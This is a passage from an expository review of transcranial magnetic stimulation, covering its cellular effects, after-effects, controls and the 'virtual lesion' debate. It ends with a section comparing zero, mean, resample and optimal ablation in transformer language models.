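A magnetic pulse probably acts on axons, especially those coated in myelin, a fatty insulation. A shorter pulse has to be stronger to make a muscle twitch, and how much stronger depends on how quickly the stimulated part of the neuron responds. In the motor cortex, this trade-off implies a time constant of 150 to 300 microseconds, according to *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, a consensus paper by Siebner, Funke and colleagues (2022). Nerves outside the brain have similar time constants, while the cell bodies of neurons respond much more slowly.

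The electric field induced by a magnetic pulse affects axons most at their ends and at sharp bends. The field is almost uniform on the scale of a single neuron, so in a straight stretch of axon, about as much charge flows into each short segment as flows out, and the voltage across the membrane barely changes. At the end of an axon, charge builds up and can push the voltage past the threshold for firing. A sharp bend has a similar effect. In detailed computer models, thresholds are lowest at axon terminals in the crowns of the cortex's folds, where the field is also strongest.

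Setlak, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Precision in Delivery, Variability in Response*, consider the exact site where firing starts unresolved. Models that include few of an axon's branches tend to predict other sites, such as bends in the white matter just below the cortex. Measurements in the cerebellum add to the doubt. *Cellular Mechanisms of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in Climbing Fibers and Purkinje Neurons* reports that firing began near a bend in one type of axon and around the cell body in Purkinje cells, at thresholds very different from those in simulations. Neurons in the cerebral cortex are shaped differently, so these measurements don't refute the models of them, but they are a reason not to rely on simulated thresholds alone.

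An axon that ends under the coil may belong to a neuron in another region. If the pulse makes the axon fire, the signal travels forwards to its synapses and backwards to the neuron's cell body. TMS can therefore excite distant neurons that send axons to the target, as well as those that receive axons from it. Turning the coil changes the direction of the electric field, and so changes which axons respond.

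### A burst, then inhibition

The pulse also overloads recording electrodes, and in early experiments this hid the neurons' activity for up to 100 milliseconds. Li, Virtanen and colleagues (2017), in *Lifting the veil on the dynamics of neuronal activities*, built an amplifier that recovers within a millisecond and used it in the motor cortex of anaesthetised rats. Firing peaked about 20 milliseconds after the pulse, stopped for a long time, and then rebounded. The sequence lasted about 300 milliseconds. TMS excites inhibitory neurons too, and the GABA they release probably causes the pause.

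How neurons responded in the first few milliseconds depended on the direction of the current. A current running from back to front made them fire in volleys at 1–1.5 and 2.5–4.5 milliseconds. They hardly fired in the first 6 milliseconds when the current ran from the midline outwards, although the rat's forelimb twitched with either direction. Li, Virtanen and colleagues think the outward current directly excited axons on their way to the spinal cord, and any signals travelling back to the cell bodies would have arrived too early to record.

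In *Neural effects of transcranial magnetic stimulation at the single-cell level* (2019), Romero, Davare and colleagues recorded neurons in two awake macaques while the animals reached for and grasped a ball. The magnetic pulse was 20% stronger than the weakest one that moved a finger or wrist when aimed at the motor cortex. In a parietal area involved in grasping, 132 of 476 neurons (28%) responded. Of these, 77% fired more than usual, 17% fired less, and 7% did both at different times. The most common response was a burst lasting less than 50 milliseconds.

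Nearly all of this happened in a patch of cortex less than 2 mm across, although a simulation of the electric field had predicted about 20 mm. The simulation assumed that neurons would fire wherever the field exceeded 83% of its maximum, the level corresponding to the weakest pulse that causes a movement. The patch that responded was the area where the field exceeded 95% of its maximum. Even at the centre of the patch, only 64% of neurons responded.

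The pulse's reach may be somewhat larger. Romero and colleagues ignored the first 10 milliseconds after each pulse because of interference. They doubt that they missed much, since 89% of the responses they saw lasted at least 40 milliseconds, but those responses would not include one from a neuron that fired once at 3 milliseconds and then stopped. Slow rhythms in the neurons' firing also grew stronger well outside the patch.

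Forty-one neurons responded to both the pulse and the grasp. When the pulse came as the monkey lifted its hand, these neurons were on average less active 300 to 700 milliseconds later, and both monkeys took longer to grasp the ball. The lost activity could have slowed them, but so could the burst the pulse caused, by disturbing the connected premotor cortex. Romero and colleagues favour the loss of activity, because a pulse 400 milliseconds after the hand lift also caused a burst but did not slow the grasp. This result isn't decisive, because less of the movement was left to slow by then.

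| Animals | Measurement | Early effect of one pulse | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised rats | Firing in the motor cortex | Excitation, peaking at about 20 ms | A pause and a rebound, over by about 300 ms |
| Awake macaques | Firing in the parietal cortex | A burst, over within about 100 ms | Less grasp-related firing at 300–700 ms |
| Lightly anaesthetised monkeys | Strength of 1–20 Hz rhythms inside the brain | An increase for about 400 ms | A decrease until about 1,500 ms, with a rebound at some electrodes |

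The last row comes from *Dose-dependent power and connectivity modulation of low frequency oscillations*, which measured rhythms rather than firing. Anaesthesia may prolong the effects. Other researchers had reported suppressed firing for up to two seconds in anaesthetised animals, but Romero and colleagues did not see this in awake ones. In every case, the brain's response lasted hundreds of times longer than the pulse.

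### Single pulses, trains and lasting protocols

Experimenters use single pulses to disturb a region at a chosen moment in a task. A short train during the task makes the disturbance stronger or longer. Three pulses at 15 per second, for example, span 133 milliseconds, so the later pulses reach tissue still responding to the first, and the effect of the train need not be three times that of one pulse.

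Repetitive protocols are meant to change the cortex for minutes after the stimulation ends, so that the person can do the task with the coil switched off. Researchers traditionally expected about one pulse per second to make the cortex less excitable and faster rates to make it more excitable.

Theta burst stimulation is quicker. It consists of groups of three pulses, 20 milliseconds apart, with a new group every 200 milliseconds. The continuous version delivers 600 pulses in 40 seconds without a break. The intermittent version delivers the same number in 2-second trains, one every 10 seconds, and takes just over three minutes. In the original experiments on the motor cortex, the continuous version made muscle responses to single test pulses smaller for nearly an hour, and the intermittent version made them larger for about 15 minutes.

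Recordings in animals confirm that after-effects can occur. Romero, Merken and colleagues found that continuous theta burst stimulation had pronounced and long-lasting effects on neurons in awake macaques (*Neural effects of continuous theta-burst stimulation in macaque parietal neurons*, 2022). In anaesthetised cats, five minutes of stimulation at 0.8 pulses per second reduced firing in the visual cortex, according to *Bursting thalamic responses in awake monkey contribute to visual detection*.

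### How reliable the after-effects are

In people, the after-effects vary widely. Setlak and colleagues describe a collaboration that pooled data on theta burst from 430 healthy people in 22 studies. The outcome varied with the size of a person's muscle responses before stimulation, the muscle, the time of day, the stimulator and the time of measurement. These factors affected the two versions of theta burst differently. In other experiments, doubling the number of pulses reversed the expected effects, and tensing the muscle during or after stimulation changed or reversed them.

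Janssens and Sack (2021), in *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Oscillatory Brain State*, cite a study in which only one person in four showed the expected pattern. If that pattern was an increase after the intermittent version and a decrease after the continuous one, a quarter of people would also show it if each response were equally likely to rise or fall at random. The same person can also respond differently on different days. In another study, intermittent theta burst increased muscle responses by about 23% on average in one session and by 6% in a second session about eight days later.

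Older protocols have similar problems. In a sham-controlled study with repeated sessions, neither 1 nor 10 pulses per second had a significant average effect on the motor cortex, and individual results were poorly reproducible.

Some of this variation comes from errors in aiming the coil. In 42 people, coils placed using a measuring cap missed the target by 10.7 mm on average. Neuronavigation, which tracks the coil against a scan of the person's brain, reduced this to 0.3 mm. That figure excludes errors in matching the scan to the head, and the overall error in a simulation was 2.2 to 3.6 mm. If human neurons respond in a patch as small as the one in the macaques, even a well-aimed pulse could miss the intended cells. Setlak and colleagues stress that accurate aiming can't remove variation from the brain itself.

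Variable after-effects are a serious problem for knockout experiments, particularly outside the motor cortex, where no muscle twitch shows whether the stimulation worked. If a researcher applies continuous theta burst to the parietal cortex and finds no deficit, the region may not matter for the task, or the stimulation may not have suppressed it in those people on that day. The researcher can't determine which is true from the average muscle response to motor cortex stimulation in other people.

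### Spread to connected regions

The neurons that fire under the coil pass signals to other regions. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, shows activity spreading from the motor cortex to nearby areas within 5–10 milliseconds and to the opposite hemisphere within about 20. Functional MRI also shows responses in structures below the cortex, where the electric field is too weak to excite neurons directly. Like diaschisis, these are remote effects, but they begin with extra input rather than a loss of input.

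The pulse can directly fire only a small patch of neurons and still produce this wide spread, because EEG mostly picks up the input that neurons receive, and a few strongly active cells can supply input to many areas. The activity seems to spread along the brain's wiring. In one experiment that Setlak and colleagues review, a map of each person's white matter predicted the spread better than correlations between regions' activity at rest did. If the pulse changes behaviour, the cause may therefore be in a connected region. Siebner, Hartwigsen and colleagues (2009), in *How does transcranial magnetic stimulation modify neuronal activity in the brain?*, point out that the stimulated area might have no part in the task.

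How far the activity spreads depends on what the brain is doing. During non-REM sleep, a pulse causes a larger local response than it does during waking, but much less activity spreads to distant areas. Janssens and Sack describe an experiment in their laboratory that combined TMS, EEG and functional MRI in four people. They applied three-pulse trains to the premotor cortex. When the alpha rhythm, an oscillation at around 10 Hz, was stronger just before a train, the response was weaker both under the coil and in connected regions. This result comes from only two people, because the other two did not show reliable activation of the motor network. Among studies that measured muscle twitches, some found smaller twitches when alpha was strong, one found larger twitches, and others found no relation.

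In the macaques, the burst peaked at a lower rate when the pulse came in the middle of the grasp, while the neurons were active, than when it came at the start. One might expect the opposite, because active neurons are closer to their firing threshold. Giving every participant the same pulse therefore doesn't guarantee the same disturbance, and the pulse's effect on a region may also differ between tasks that engage it differently.

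### Clicks, twitches and controls

The coil clicks loudly, and the pulse excites nerves in the scalp and can make muscles in the face, jaw or neck twitch. Some people blink, as early as 10 milliseconds after the pulse. Even with the coil over the hand area of the motor cortex, the current can excite the facial nerve at the base of the skull. Any of these effects might startle or distract a person enough to change their performance.

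The sensations caused by TMS also produce brain activity. The typical EEG response to a sudden sound or touch is a negative wave at 100–120 milliseconds and a positive one at 180–200, and TMS often evokes both. Earphones that play noise can hide the click, and foam under the coil reduces the vibration that reaches the ear through the skull. But foam moves the coil away from the brain, so the experimenter may need a stronger pulse. Ziemann and colleagues know of no attempt that has completely hidden all the sensations.

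Sham stimulation is meant to reproduce the sensations of TMS without stimulating the brain. The simplest kind only clicks. A more realistic sham adds a mild electric shock to the scalp, and can evoke EEG responses that resemble the responses to real TMS. If a real pulse impairs performance and a realistic sham does not, the click is an unlikely cause. The scalp sensation is harder to exclude, because a shock from skin electrodes may not feel like a magnetic pulse and can't reproduce the excitation of nerves at the base of the skull. Subtracting the sham response from the real one is risky, because the brain's response to the sensations shrinks when people can predict the pulse.

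The other common control is a real pulse over a different part of the head. This keeps the click and the scalp sensation, and it can show that an impairment depends on where the coil is. But twitches differ between sites, and are strongest near the muscles at the sides of the head. The pulse also stimulates the brain at the control site and may affect the task through that area's connections, which would hide a real difference between the sites.

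Valero-Cabre, Wattiez and colleagues (2012), in *Frontal Non-Invasive Neurostimulation Modulates Antisaccade Preparation in Non-Human Primates*, used both controls in two macaques that had to look away from a target. Real pulses over the frontal eye field changed how long the monkeys took to start the eye movement. Sham pulses there and real pulses at a control site did not. These results rule out the click as the cause, along with any effect that a real pulse has regardless of where it lands. They don't fully exclude a twitch or blink that only a real pulse near the front of the head would cause, which is a particular worry in an eye-movement task.

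Stroke patients provide a different kind of control, because a pulse over dead cortex still makes a click and stimulates the scalp. Siebner, Funke and colleagues describe a study that used masking noise and foam and often found no EEG response when the coil was over the damaged tissue, while pulses over the surrounding cortex or the opposite hemisphere consistently evoked one. At least with those precautions, most of the response must have come from the cortex under the coil and the regions connected to it.

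## Whether magnetic stimulation acts as a temporary lesion

Although a magnetic pulse starts by making neurons fire, researchers compare it to a lesion because of how it affects behaviour. In 1989, Vahe Amassian and colleagues briefly showed people three random letters and applied a single pulse over the visual cortex up to 200 milliseconds later. At some delays, people could no longer report the letters. Silvanto and Cattaneo (2017), in *Common framework for "virtual lesion" and state-dependent TMS*, give these delays as 80 to 120 milliseconds, while a 2025 review, *State-Dependent Brain Stimulation for Visual Neurorehabilitation*, gives 80 to 100. When Amassian's team moved the coil slightly to one side, the pulse mostly suppressed letters in the opposite half of the visual field, much as damage to that side of the visual cortex would.

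The pulses were strong, at 90–100% of the stimulator's maximum, and people read nearly all the letters correctly without them. These choices make sense for detecting an impairment but leave almost no room to detect an improvement.

The term "virtual lesion" came about a decade later. *The mechanism of transcranial magnetic stimulation in cognition* (Miniussi, Ruzzoli and Walsh, 2010) traces it to a 1998 review by Vincent Walsh and Alan Cowey, and to an analogy with studies of patients and animals with brain lesions. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and colleagues helped establish the term by using "virtual lesions" in the title of a 1999 paper.

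Magnetic stimulation appeals to researchers because they can test healthy people, choose the site, compare hundreds of trials with and without the pulse in the same person, and vary the pulse's timing by milliseconds. The brain also has no time for the slow reorganisation that follows a permanent lesion, although faster compensation is still possible.

According to *The “virtual lesion” approach to transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a 2019 review of pain research, if a cortical area contributes to a behaviour, stimulating it should make the behaviour worse. Researchers usually need the converse, that an area contributes if stimulating it makes the behaviour worse, but this doesn't follow. The original statement also has exceptions, because a pulse sometimes improves performance, an effect that people who thought of magnetic stimulation as a lesion called "paradoxical". Miniussi and colleagues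 object that "virtual lesion" doesn't describe a mechanism, since a pulse could impair performance either by suppressing the relevant signal or by adding random activity.

### Signal loss and added noise

A psychometric curve plots accuracy against the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of a striped pattern. With two possible answers, accuracy rises from 50% for patterns too faint to see to a ceiling near 100%. Signal detection theory explains the curve by assuming that each stimulus produces an internal signal that varies randomly from trial to trial:

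d′ = g × c ÷ σ

accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

Here c is the contrast, g is how strongly the brain responds to it, and σ is the standard deviation of the internal noise. The result, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the person can tell the two stimuli apart. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below a point x standard deviations above its mean, so accuracy is 50% when d′ is 0 and 84% when it is 2.

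Whether a pulse weakens the signal by 20% or raises the noise by 25%, the person needs 1.25 times as much contrast to reach any given accuracy. Both changes produce the same curve, so in this model we can't tell from the curve which one occurred.

Noise can even help if a decision depends on a signal crossing a fixed threshold. Suppose a unit that fires above 1.5, like the one in the earlier worked example, receives 1.4 when a signal is present and 0.4 when it is absent. It never fires, so it is right half the time. If noise randomly adds or subtracts 0.2, the unit fires on half of the trials with a signal and none of the trials without it, and accuracy rises to 75%. If the noise adds or subtracts 2, the unit fires half the time regardless of the signal, and accuracy falls back to 50%.

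This benefit from a little noise is called stochastic resonance. If a pulse adds noise, it could improve performance with stimuli just below the threshold and impair it with stimuli just above, which would make the psychometric curve shallower.

In a third account, the pulse adds or removes activity depending on what each group of neurons is doing when the pulse arrives. The curve could then shift in either direction, so testing this account requires changing the neurons' state before the pulse.

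### Experiments on signal and noise

Experimenters can try to separate signal loss from noise by adding noise to the picture itself. If the image noise and the internal noise are independent, the contrast that a person needs is

threshold = k × √(N² + σ²) ÷ g

where N is the amount of image noise and k is a constant. With k, σ and g all set to 1, the two accounts make different predictions.

| Effect of the pulse | Threshold without image noise | Threshold with image noise of 3 |
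|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Weakens the signal by 20% | 1.25 (25% higher) | 3.95 (25% higher) |
| Raises internal noise by 25% | 1.25 (25% higher) | 3.25 (3% higher) |

Harris, Clifford and Miniussi (2008), in *The Functional Effect of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex multiplied the effect of image noise on thresholds, as the signal-loss account predicts. If the pulses had added independent noise, strong image noise should have swamped their effect. The researchers found no evidence of such added noise.

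This is good evidence against independent noise, but it doesn't fit every kind of signal loss. If the pulse had weakened the brain's response to the whole picture, it would have weakened the image noise too, and the threshold in the last column would again be 3.25. The pulse may instead have weakened the pattern relative to the image noise, or added noise that grows with the noise already present.

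Experiments on the motion area MT have led to conflicting conclusions about how TMS affects perception. Ruzzoli, Marzi and Miniussi (2010) concluded in *The Neural Mechanisms of the Effects of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Perception* that TMS adds noise. Ruzzoli, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2011), who included Marzi and Miniussi, varied the noise in a moving stimulus and concluded in *The effect of TMS on visual motion sensitivity* that a single pulse mainly weakens the signal.

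Perini, Cattaneo and colleagues (2012), in *Occipital Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Has an Activity-Dependent Suppressive Effect*, point out that the 2010 experiment used three pulses per trial, whose overlapping effects might explain the difference. They also note that the average curve became shallower, as it would if stimulation added noise, but that fewer than half of the participants showed this pattern.

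Confidence ratings can also help separate the accounts. In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011) showed six people a small bar for 33 milliseconds. They had to say whether it tilted left or right and whether their confidence was high or low. A magnetic pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared, over the visual cortex or, in control blocks, over the top of the head. The pulse was at 80% of the strength needed to produce phosphenes, the flashes of light that people see when a pulse excites the visual cortex.

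Pulses over the visual cortex lowered d′ in all six people, by 0.16 on average, which amounts to about 2.5% fewer correct answers. Yet five of the six reported high confidence more often. To see why this favours noise as the explanation, suppose that d′ is normally 1.5 and that people feel confident whenever the internal signal is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint between left and right.

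| Condition | Correct | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 77% | 44% |
| Noise rises by 12% | 75% | 47% |
| Signal weakens enough to reduce accuracy equally | 75% | 42% |

Added noise makes the signal strong enough for a confident answer more often, though sometimes for the wrong answer. Rahnev and colleagues compared five models, and in the best one the pulse only increased the noise, by about 12%. No participant noticed any difference between the blocks, which makes it less likely that people simply became more willing to report high confidence during real stimulation of the visual cortex.

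By "noise", Rahnev and colleagues mean variation in what the person perceives, which could arise because the pulse suppresses some neurons and excites others. They don't claim that TMS always adds noise. In another experiment they discuss, a stronger pulse reduced accuracy by about 20%, and people also became less aware of the stimulus.

### Adaptation and priming

Neurons with different preferences often lie close together, so a coil can't target one group alone. But an experimenter can use adaptation to change the state of one group before the pulse. After someone stares at red, for example, neurons that prefer red respond less for a while, and a grey surface looks slightly green.

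In 2007, Silvanto and colleagues had people look at a uniform red field for 30 seconds and then used TMS to produce phosphenes, which looked red. Silvanto and Cattaneo argue that random noise can't explain this. Noise could weaken the effect of adaptation but not reverse it, because it wouldn't make the adapted neurons more active than their neighbours.

Perini and colleagues tested several accounts at once by measuring psychometric curves with and without adaptation. Six people, two of them authors, judged which way a striped patch tilted. In some blocks, they first watched vertical stripes flicker for 70 seconds, then for another four seconds before each trial. The experimenters delivered a single pulse at 120% of the phosphene threshold as the test stripes appeared. On control trials, they held the coil 1–2 cm away from the head. Each person completed 1,920 trials.

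| Account of the pulse | Prediction without adaptation | Prediction after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| It weakens signals | Worse; curve shifts right | Worse; curve shifts right |
| It mainly excites the less active neurons | Lower ceiling at high contrast | Lower ceiling at high contrast |
| It adds noise, with an effect that depends on contrast | Better just below threshold, worse just above | The same |
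| It adds noise, and adaptation works like a weaker pulse | Worse | Better, mostly at low to medium contrast |
| **Result** | **Worse; curve shifted right** | **Better; curve shifted left** |

The pulse raised every participant's threshold on average across the unadapted trials and lowered it after adaptation. It did not significantly change the slope or ceiling of either curve. The fourth account correctly predicts the direction of both threshold changes, but it also predicts a shallower slope after adaptation. With only six people, the experiment could have missed a small change in slope.

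Adaptation also made the task harder, lowering accuracy from 75% to 64%. Difficulty alone can change the effect of TMS. In an experiment by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, weak pulses improved motion judgments that people normally got right 60% of the time, while strong pulses impaired judgments they normally got right 85% of the time. But difficulty alone doesn't explain Perini and colleagues' result, because their pulses were strong and improved sensitivity to faint stripes only after people had adapted.

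Perini and colleagues suggest that the pulse suppresses whichever neurons are most active. Before adaptation, these would be mainly excitatory, so suppressing them would impair vision. After adaptation, inhibition would dominate, and suppressing it would let the remaining neurons respond. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not record from any neurons.

### Facilitatory and suppressive ranges

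Silvanto and Cattaneo's explanation depends on the strength of the pulse. They start from a 2003 experiment by Moliadze and colleagues on the visual cortex of cats. Weak pulses, below half the stimulator's maximum, increased firing for up to 200 milliseconds. Stronger pulses suppressed firing for the first 100–200 milliseconds, then increased it for longer.

In the model, each group of neurons therefore has a lower range of pulse strengths that excites it and a higher range that suppresses it. A less excitable group needs a stronger pulse for the same effect, so both of its ranges are higher. A person's performance depends on the difference in activity between the neurons that favour each answer.

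This example uses made-up numbers to show how one pulse can both help and harm. Suppose a pulse's effective strength for a group is its actual strength multiplied by the group's excitability. An effective strength below 30 does nothing, one between 30 and 60 adds 5 to the group's activity, and one above 60 subtracts 5.

The person has to detect motion to the right. Normally, the target drives the right-preferring neurons to an activity of 20 and inhibits the left-preferring ones, which have an activity of 10. The right-preferring neurons have an excitability of 1, and the left-preferring ones have an excitability of 0.6. After the person adapts to rightward motion, the right-preferring neurons reach an activity of only 12 and their excitability falls to 0.6. The left-preferring neurons still have an activity of 10, but their excitability rises to 1.

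| Pulse strength | Right minus left, normally | Right minus left, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| No pulse | 20 − 10 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| 40 | 25 − 10 = 15 | 12 − 15 = −3 |
| 55 | 25 − 15 = 10 | 17 − 15 = 2 |
| 80 | 15 − 15 = 0 | 17 − 5 = 12 |
| 120 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

Without adaptation, a pulse of 80 suppresses the right-preferring neurons and excites the left-preferring ones, which removes all evidence of the target. After adaptation, the same pulse does the reverse and makes the target much easier to detect. A pulse of 40 makes the target easier to detect without adaptation, but harder to detect after it. The strongest pulse leaves the difference in activity between the two groups unchanged but makes both less active, and Silvanto and Cattaneo predict that people would then tend to report no motion.

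### Whether the model can be refuted

Silvanto and Cattaneo say experimenters can refute the model by varying the pulse strength. Two experiments have tried this with priming, in which people briefly see a pattern before the target. In the first, pulses at 120% of the phosphene threshold helped people detect targets that did not match the earlier pattern, while pulses at 90% had no effect. *Nonlinear interaction between stimulation intensity and initial brain state* (Silvanto and Cattaneo, 2021) describes the second, in which pulses at 120% impaired performance when the target fully matched the pattern, and pulses at 60% improved it.

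These results fit the model, but two strengths per experiment are a weak test. The model doesn't specify in advance where each range begins or ends, and the table contains improvements, impairments and no change, so almost any result at a single strength could fit one of the ranges. The order of effects as strength increases is much harder to fit after the fact. In an ordinary detection task, the same person should improve with the weakest effective pulses, show no change with somewhat stronger ones, and get worse with stronger pulses still. If the weakest pulses impaired detection and stronger ones improved it, the model would be wrong.

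An independent measure of excitability would also help. In 2011, Guzman-Lopez, Silvanto and Seemungal reported that adapting to motion makes it easier to produce phosphenes by stimulating MT. This seems to conflict with the model, in which adapted neurons are harder to excite. The phosphenes might come from other neurons in MT that had not adapted, but an experimenter would have to show this.

The assumptions about single neurons are uncertain too. Most of the neurons that responded in Romero and colleagues' macaques fired more, whereas the cats' neurons first went quiet after a strong pulse. The two experiments tested different brain areas, though, and pulse strengths are hard to compare across species. The model assumes that neurons driven by the target respond to weaker pulses than inhibited ones do, but Siebner and colleagues mention an argument that active neurons would respond less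 to stimulation because they have a lower membrane resistance.

Perini and colleagues' result may not fit the model either, although it looks like the example above. People had adapted to vertical stripes, and the test stripes tilted only 1.25–2.5 degrees to either side of vertical, so the neurons favouring each answer had presumably adapted about equally. It isn't clear why the pulse would then excite one group and suppress the other.

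### The frontal eye field

Bell and Bultitude describe an apparent case of TMS and permanent damage changing behaviour in opposite directions, which should not happen if a pulse worked like a lesion. Permanent damage to the frontal eye field impairs people's ability to hold back unwanted eye movements, while TMS over the same area enhances it.

*The role of the frontal eye fields in the oculomotor inhibition* (Van der Stigchel, van Koningsbruggen and colleagues, 2012) provides some of the evidence from patients. In the usual task, a spot appears on one side and the person has to look to the other side. Patients with damage to the frontal eye field make more errors or respond more slowly when the task involves the side opposite the lesion. *Delayed oculomotor inhibition in patients with lesions* (2013) attributes a related deficit to slower inhibitory signals.

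The TMS evidence comes from *The role of the frontal eye fields in oculomotor competition* (2013), in which people looked for a target while a distractor competed for their attention. A pulse over the frontal eye field opposite the target reduced interference from a distractor on the other side. Pulses over the frontal eye field on the target's side or over the top of the head did not.

But the pulse also sped up eye movements towards the side opposite the coil, whether to the target or the distractor. Better inhibition should not make people look at a distractor sooner. A simpler explanation is that the pulse excited the frontal eye field, which favoured eye movements to the opposite side. This is plausible because electrical stimulation there can make the eyes move. If so, the experiment compared extra activity with missing tissue, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same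 effect.

The lesion results are also less consistent than the contrast suggests. Gaymard et al. (1999), in *The frontal eye field is involved in spatial short-term memory*, studied a patient with a small stroke that closely matched the frontal eye field, and concluded that the area is not involved in holding back reflexive eye movements. Larger lesions may impair this ability partly because they include neighbouring areas. The patient's stroke was recent, so slow compensation is unlikely to explain the good performance.

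Abnormal activity can impair the same kind of task. *Removal of epileptically compromised tissue in the frontal cortex restores oculomotor selection* (Van der Stigchel, Leijten and colleagues, 2019) describes a 15-year-old girl whose seizures started near her left frontal eye field. Before surgery, when she had to look away from a spot, she wrongly looked at it on 26.3% of trials if it was on the left and 7.9% if it was on the right. Two months after surgeons removed the tissue where the seizures began, she did equally well on both sides.

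This could mean that disturbed tissue did more harm than missing tissue. But two days after the operation, the error rates were still 25.0% and 11.7%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Removing the source of the abnormal activity apparently did not restore her performance at once. The effects of surgery might have hidden an immediate benefit, or areas connected to the removed tissue might have needed time to recover.

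### What a disruption supports

One can defend the virtual lesion while accepting that a pulse is not really a lesion. If a pulse impairs a task, but the same pulse elsewhere or at another time does not, it has still changed something the task depends on. Bergmann and Hartwigsen (2020) agree that brain stimulation allows causal inference in principle, but caution that researchers often oversimplify the several steps from the electric field in the tissue to a change in behaviour.

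This defence supports the claim that activity in the stimulated area, or in an area connected to it, can affect the task at that time. It does not establish that the stimulated area normally contributes to the task, because the pulse may have disturbed a connected area that does. *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*, a review of research on how people perceive actions, suggests combining TMS with brain scans to separate local effects from remote ones.

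An improvement in performance is also evidence of a causal effect, so there is no reason to treat it as paradoxical. But it doesn't mean that the area normally holds performance back. In the range model, stimulating the same neurons can improve or impair performance, depending on the pulse's strength and what the person has just seen.

Some researchers now build experiments around this dependence. *State-dependency of transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2008) already argued that a pulse's effect reflects its interaction with ongoing brain activity. The 2025 review of visual rehabilitation presents the approach as a way to move beyond "virtual neuropsychology" and compares it to microstimulation, the weak electrical stimulation of small groups of neurons. In 2026, Setlak and colleagues treated the brain's state as a source of variation. Others still use single pulses mainly to suppress vision.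 *Meta-analysis of experimental factors influencing single-pulse TMS effects* (2024) calls this technique reliable, although the timing of suppression varies between studies.

Timing remains an important advantage of TMS over permanent lesions, but the delay at which a pulse impairs performance doesn't directly show when an area processes the stimulus. The brain's response outlasts the pulse, so a pulse 80 milliseconds after the stimulus might disrupt something that happens at 130. The latest delay at which a pulse still impairs performance is more useful. If pulses after 120 milliseconds no longer impair letter reading, the visual cortex has probably already passed on most of the information the person needs. This limit depends on the experiment, because some studies have found another drop in performance with pulses at around 200 milliseconds.

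## Choosing a replacement value in artificial networks

Anyone who ablates part of an artificial network has to choose a value to replace its normal output. Researchers can't make this choice for neurons they stimulate with a magnetic coil. Deleting a unit doesn't avoid the choice, because the units in the next layer add up their inputs, and leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero.

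Much of the research on this choice concerns language models, networks that predict how a text continues. Nearly all of them are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word's position separately. Every head and block adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total that later layers take as input. Researchers usually ablate a whole head or block by overwriting its output.

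### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be a component's activation when the network processes input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare these methods, among others:

| Method | What replaces a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | μ = E[a(X)], the average activation over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), the activation on another input x′, drawn at random |
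| Counterfactual ablation | a(π(x)), the activation on π(x), an edited copy of x |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that gives the smallest average loss |

The loss measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output:

Δ = E[L(M(X, r), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact output, M(X, r) is the output when r replaces the component's activation, and L is a measure of the difference between them. E is an average over inputs, and over r too if r is random. The optimal constant is then

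a* = the value of c that minimises E[L(M(X, c), M(X))]

In counterfactual ablation, the experimenter changes only the words that matter for the task. For example, the text "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Anna passed the salt to" should continue with "Tom". The edited copy is identical except that it has three different names, so much of the replacement activation from this copy still fits the original sentence. The other four methods use a value independent of the input, which gives later layers no information about the sentence.

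### The mean and the variation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split an activation into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here δ(x) is the difference between the activation on input x and the average. Zeroing removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x), while resampling keeps μ and substitutes the deviation from another input. The threshold unit's drive had a mean of 1 and no variation, which is why only zeroing it did any harm. (In a finch, the closest equivalent of mean ablation would be giving HVC steady excitation in place of Nif's input.)

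The effect of each method is easy to calculate if the later computation is linear. Suppose a later unit outputs w × a, the loss is the squared error, and σ² is the variance of a. Then

zero ablation: Δ = w² × (μ² + σ²)

mean ablation: Δ = w² × σ²

resample ablation: Δ = w² × 2σ²

Resampling produces twice the loss of replacing with the mean because it removes one deviation from the mean and adds another, unrelated one. With w = 1, μ = 3 and σ = 1, the loss is 10 for zero-ablation, 1 for mean replacement and 2 for resampling. In this example, nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect comes from removing the mean, which is constant and so carries no information about the input.

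*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats a common objection to replacing values with zero, which is that the zero point is arbitrary. The obvious argument for zero is that it corresponds to absence, since a zeroed head adds nothing to the running total, but the same computation can put its zero in different places. For example, a unit with a drive of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 responds to every signal exactly as a unit with no drive and a threshold of 0.5 does. Zeroing the drive lowers accuracy by 50 points in the first unit and has no effect in the second.

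Using the mean also involves a choice, because the mean depends on the dataset. Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. If every sentence in the dataset ends just before a name, a head's mean output may still signal to later layers that a name comes next, which an average over ordinary text would not do.

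### Two examples where the methods disagree

The mean can be a bad replacement when later layers are nonlinear, as they usually are. Suppose an activation a is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later unit computes a², so its output is always 1. Replacing a with its mean of 0, a value that never occurs, changes the output to 0 and gives a squared error of 1. Resampling replaces a with +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1 and the squared error is 0.

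In the second example, a is still +1 or −1, but it always equals another activation, b, and the later unit computes a × b, so the output is again always 1. (Transformers do multiply activations together in places.) If the experimenter resamples a and leaves b alone, the output is 1 on the half of trials where the two agree and −1 on the rest, so the average squared error is (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2. Setting a to 0 makes the output 0 and the average squared error 1.

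| Replacement for a | Loss if the later unit computes a² | Loss if it computes a × b |
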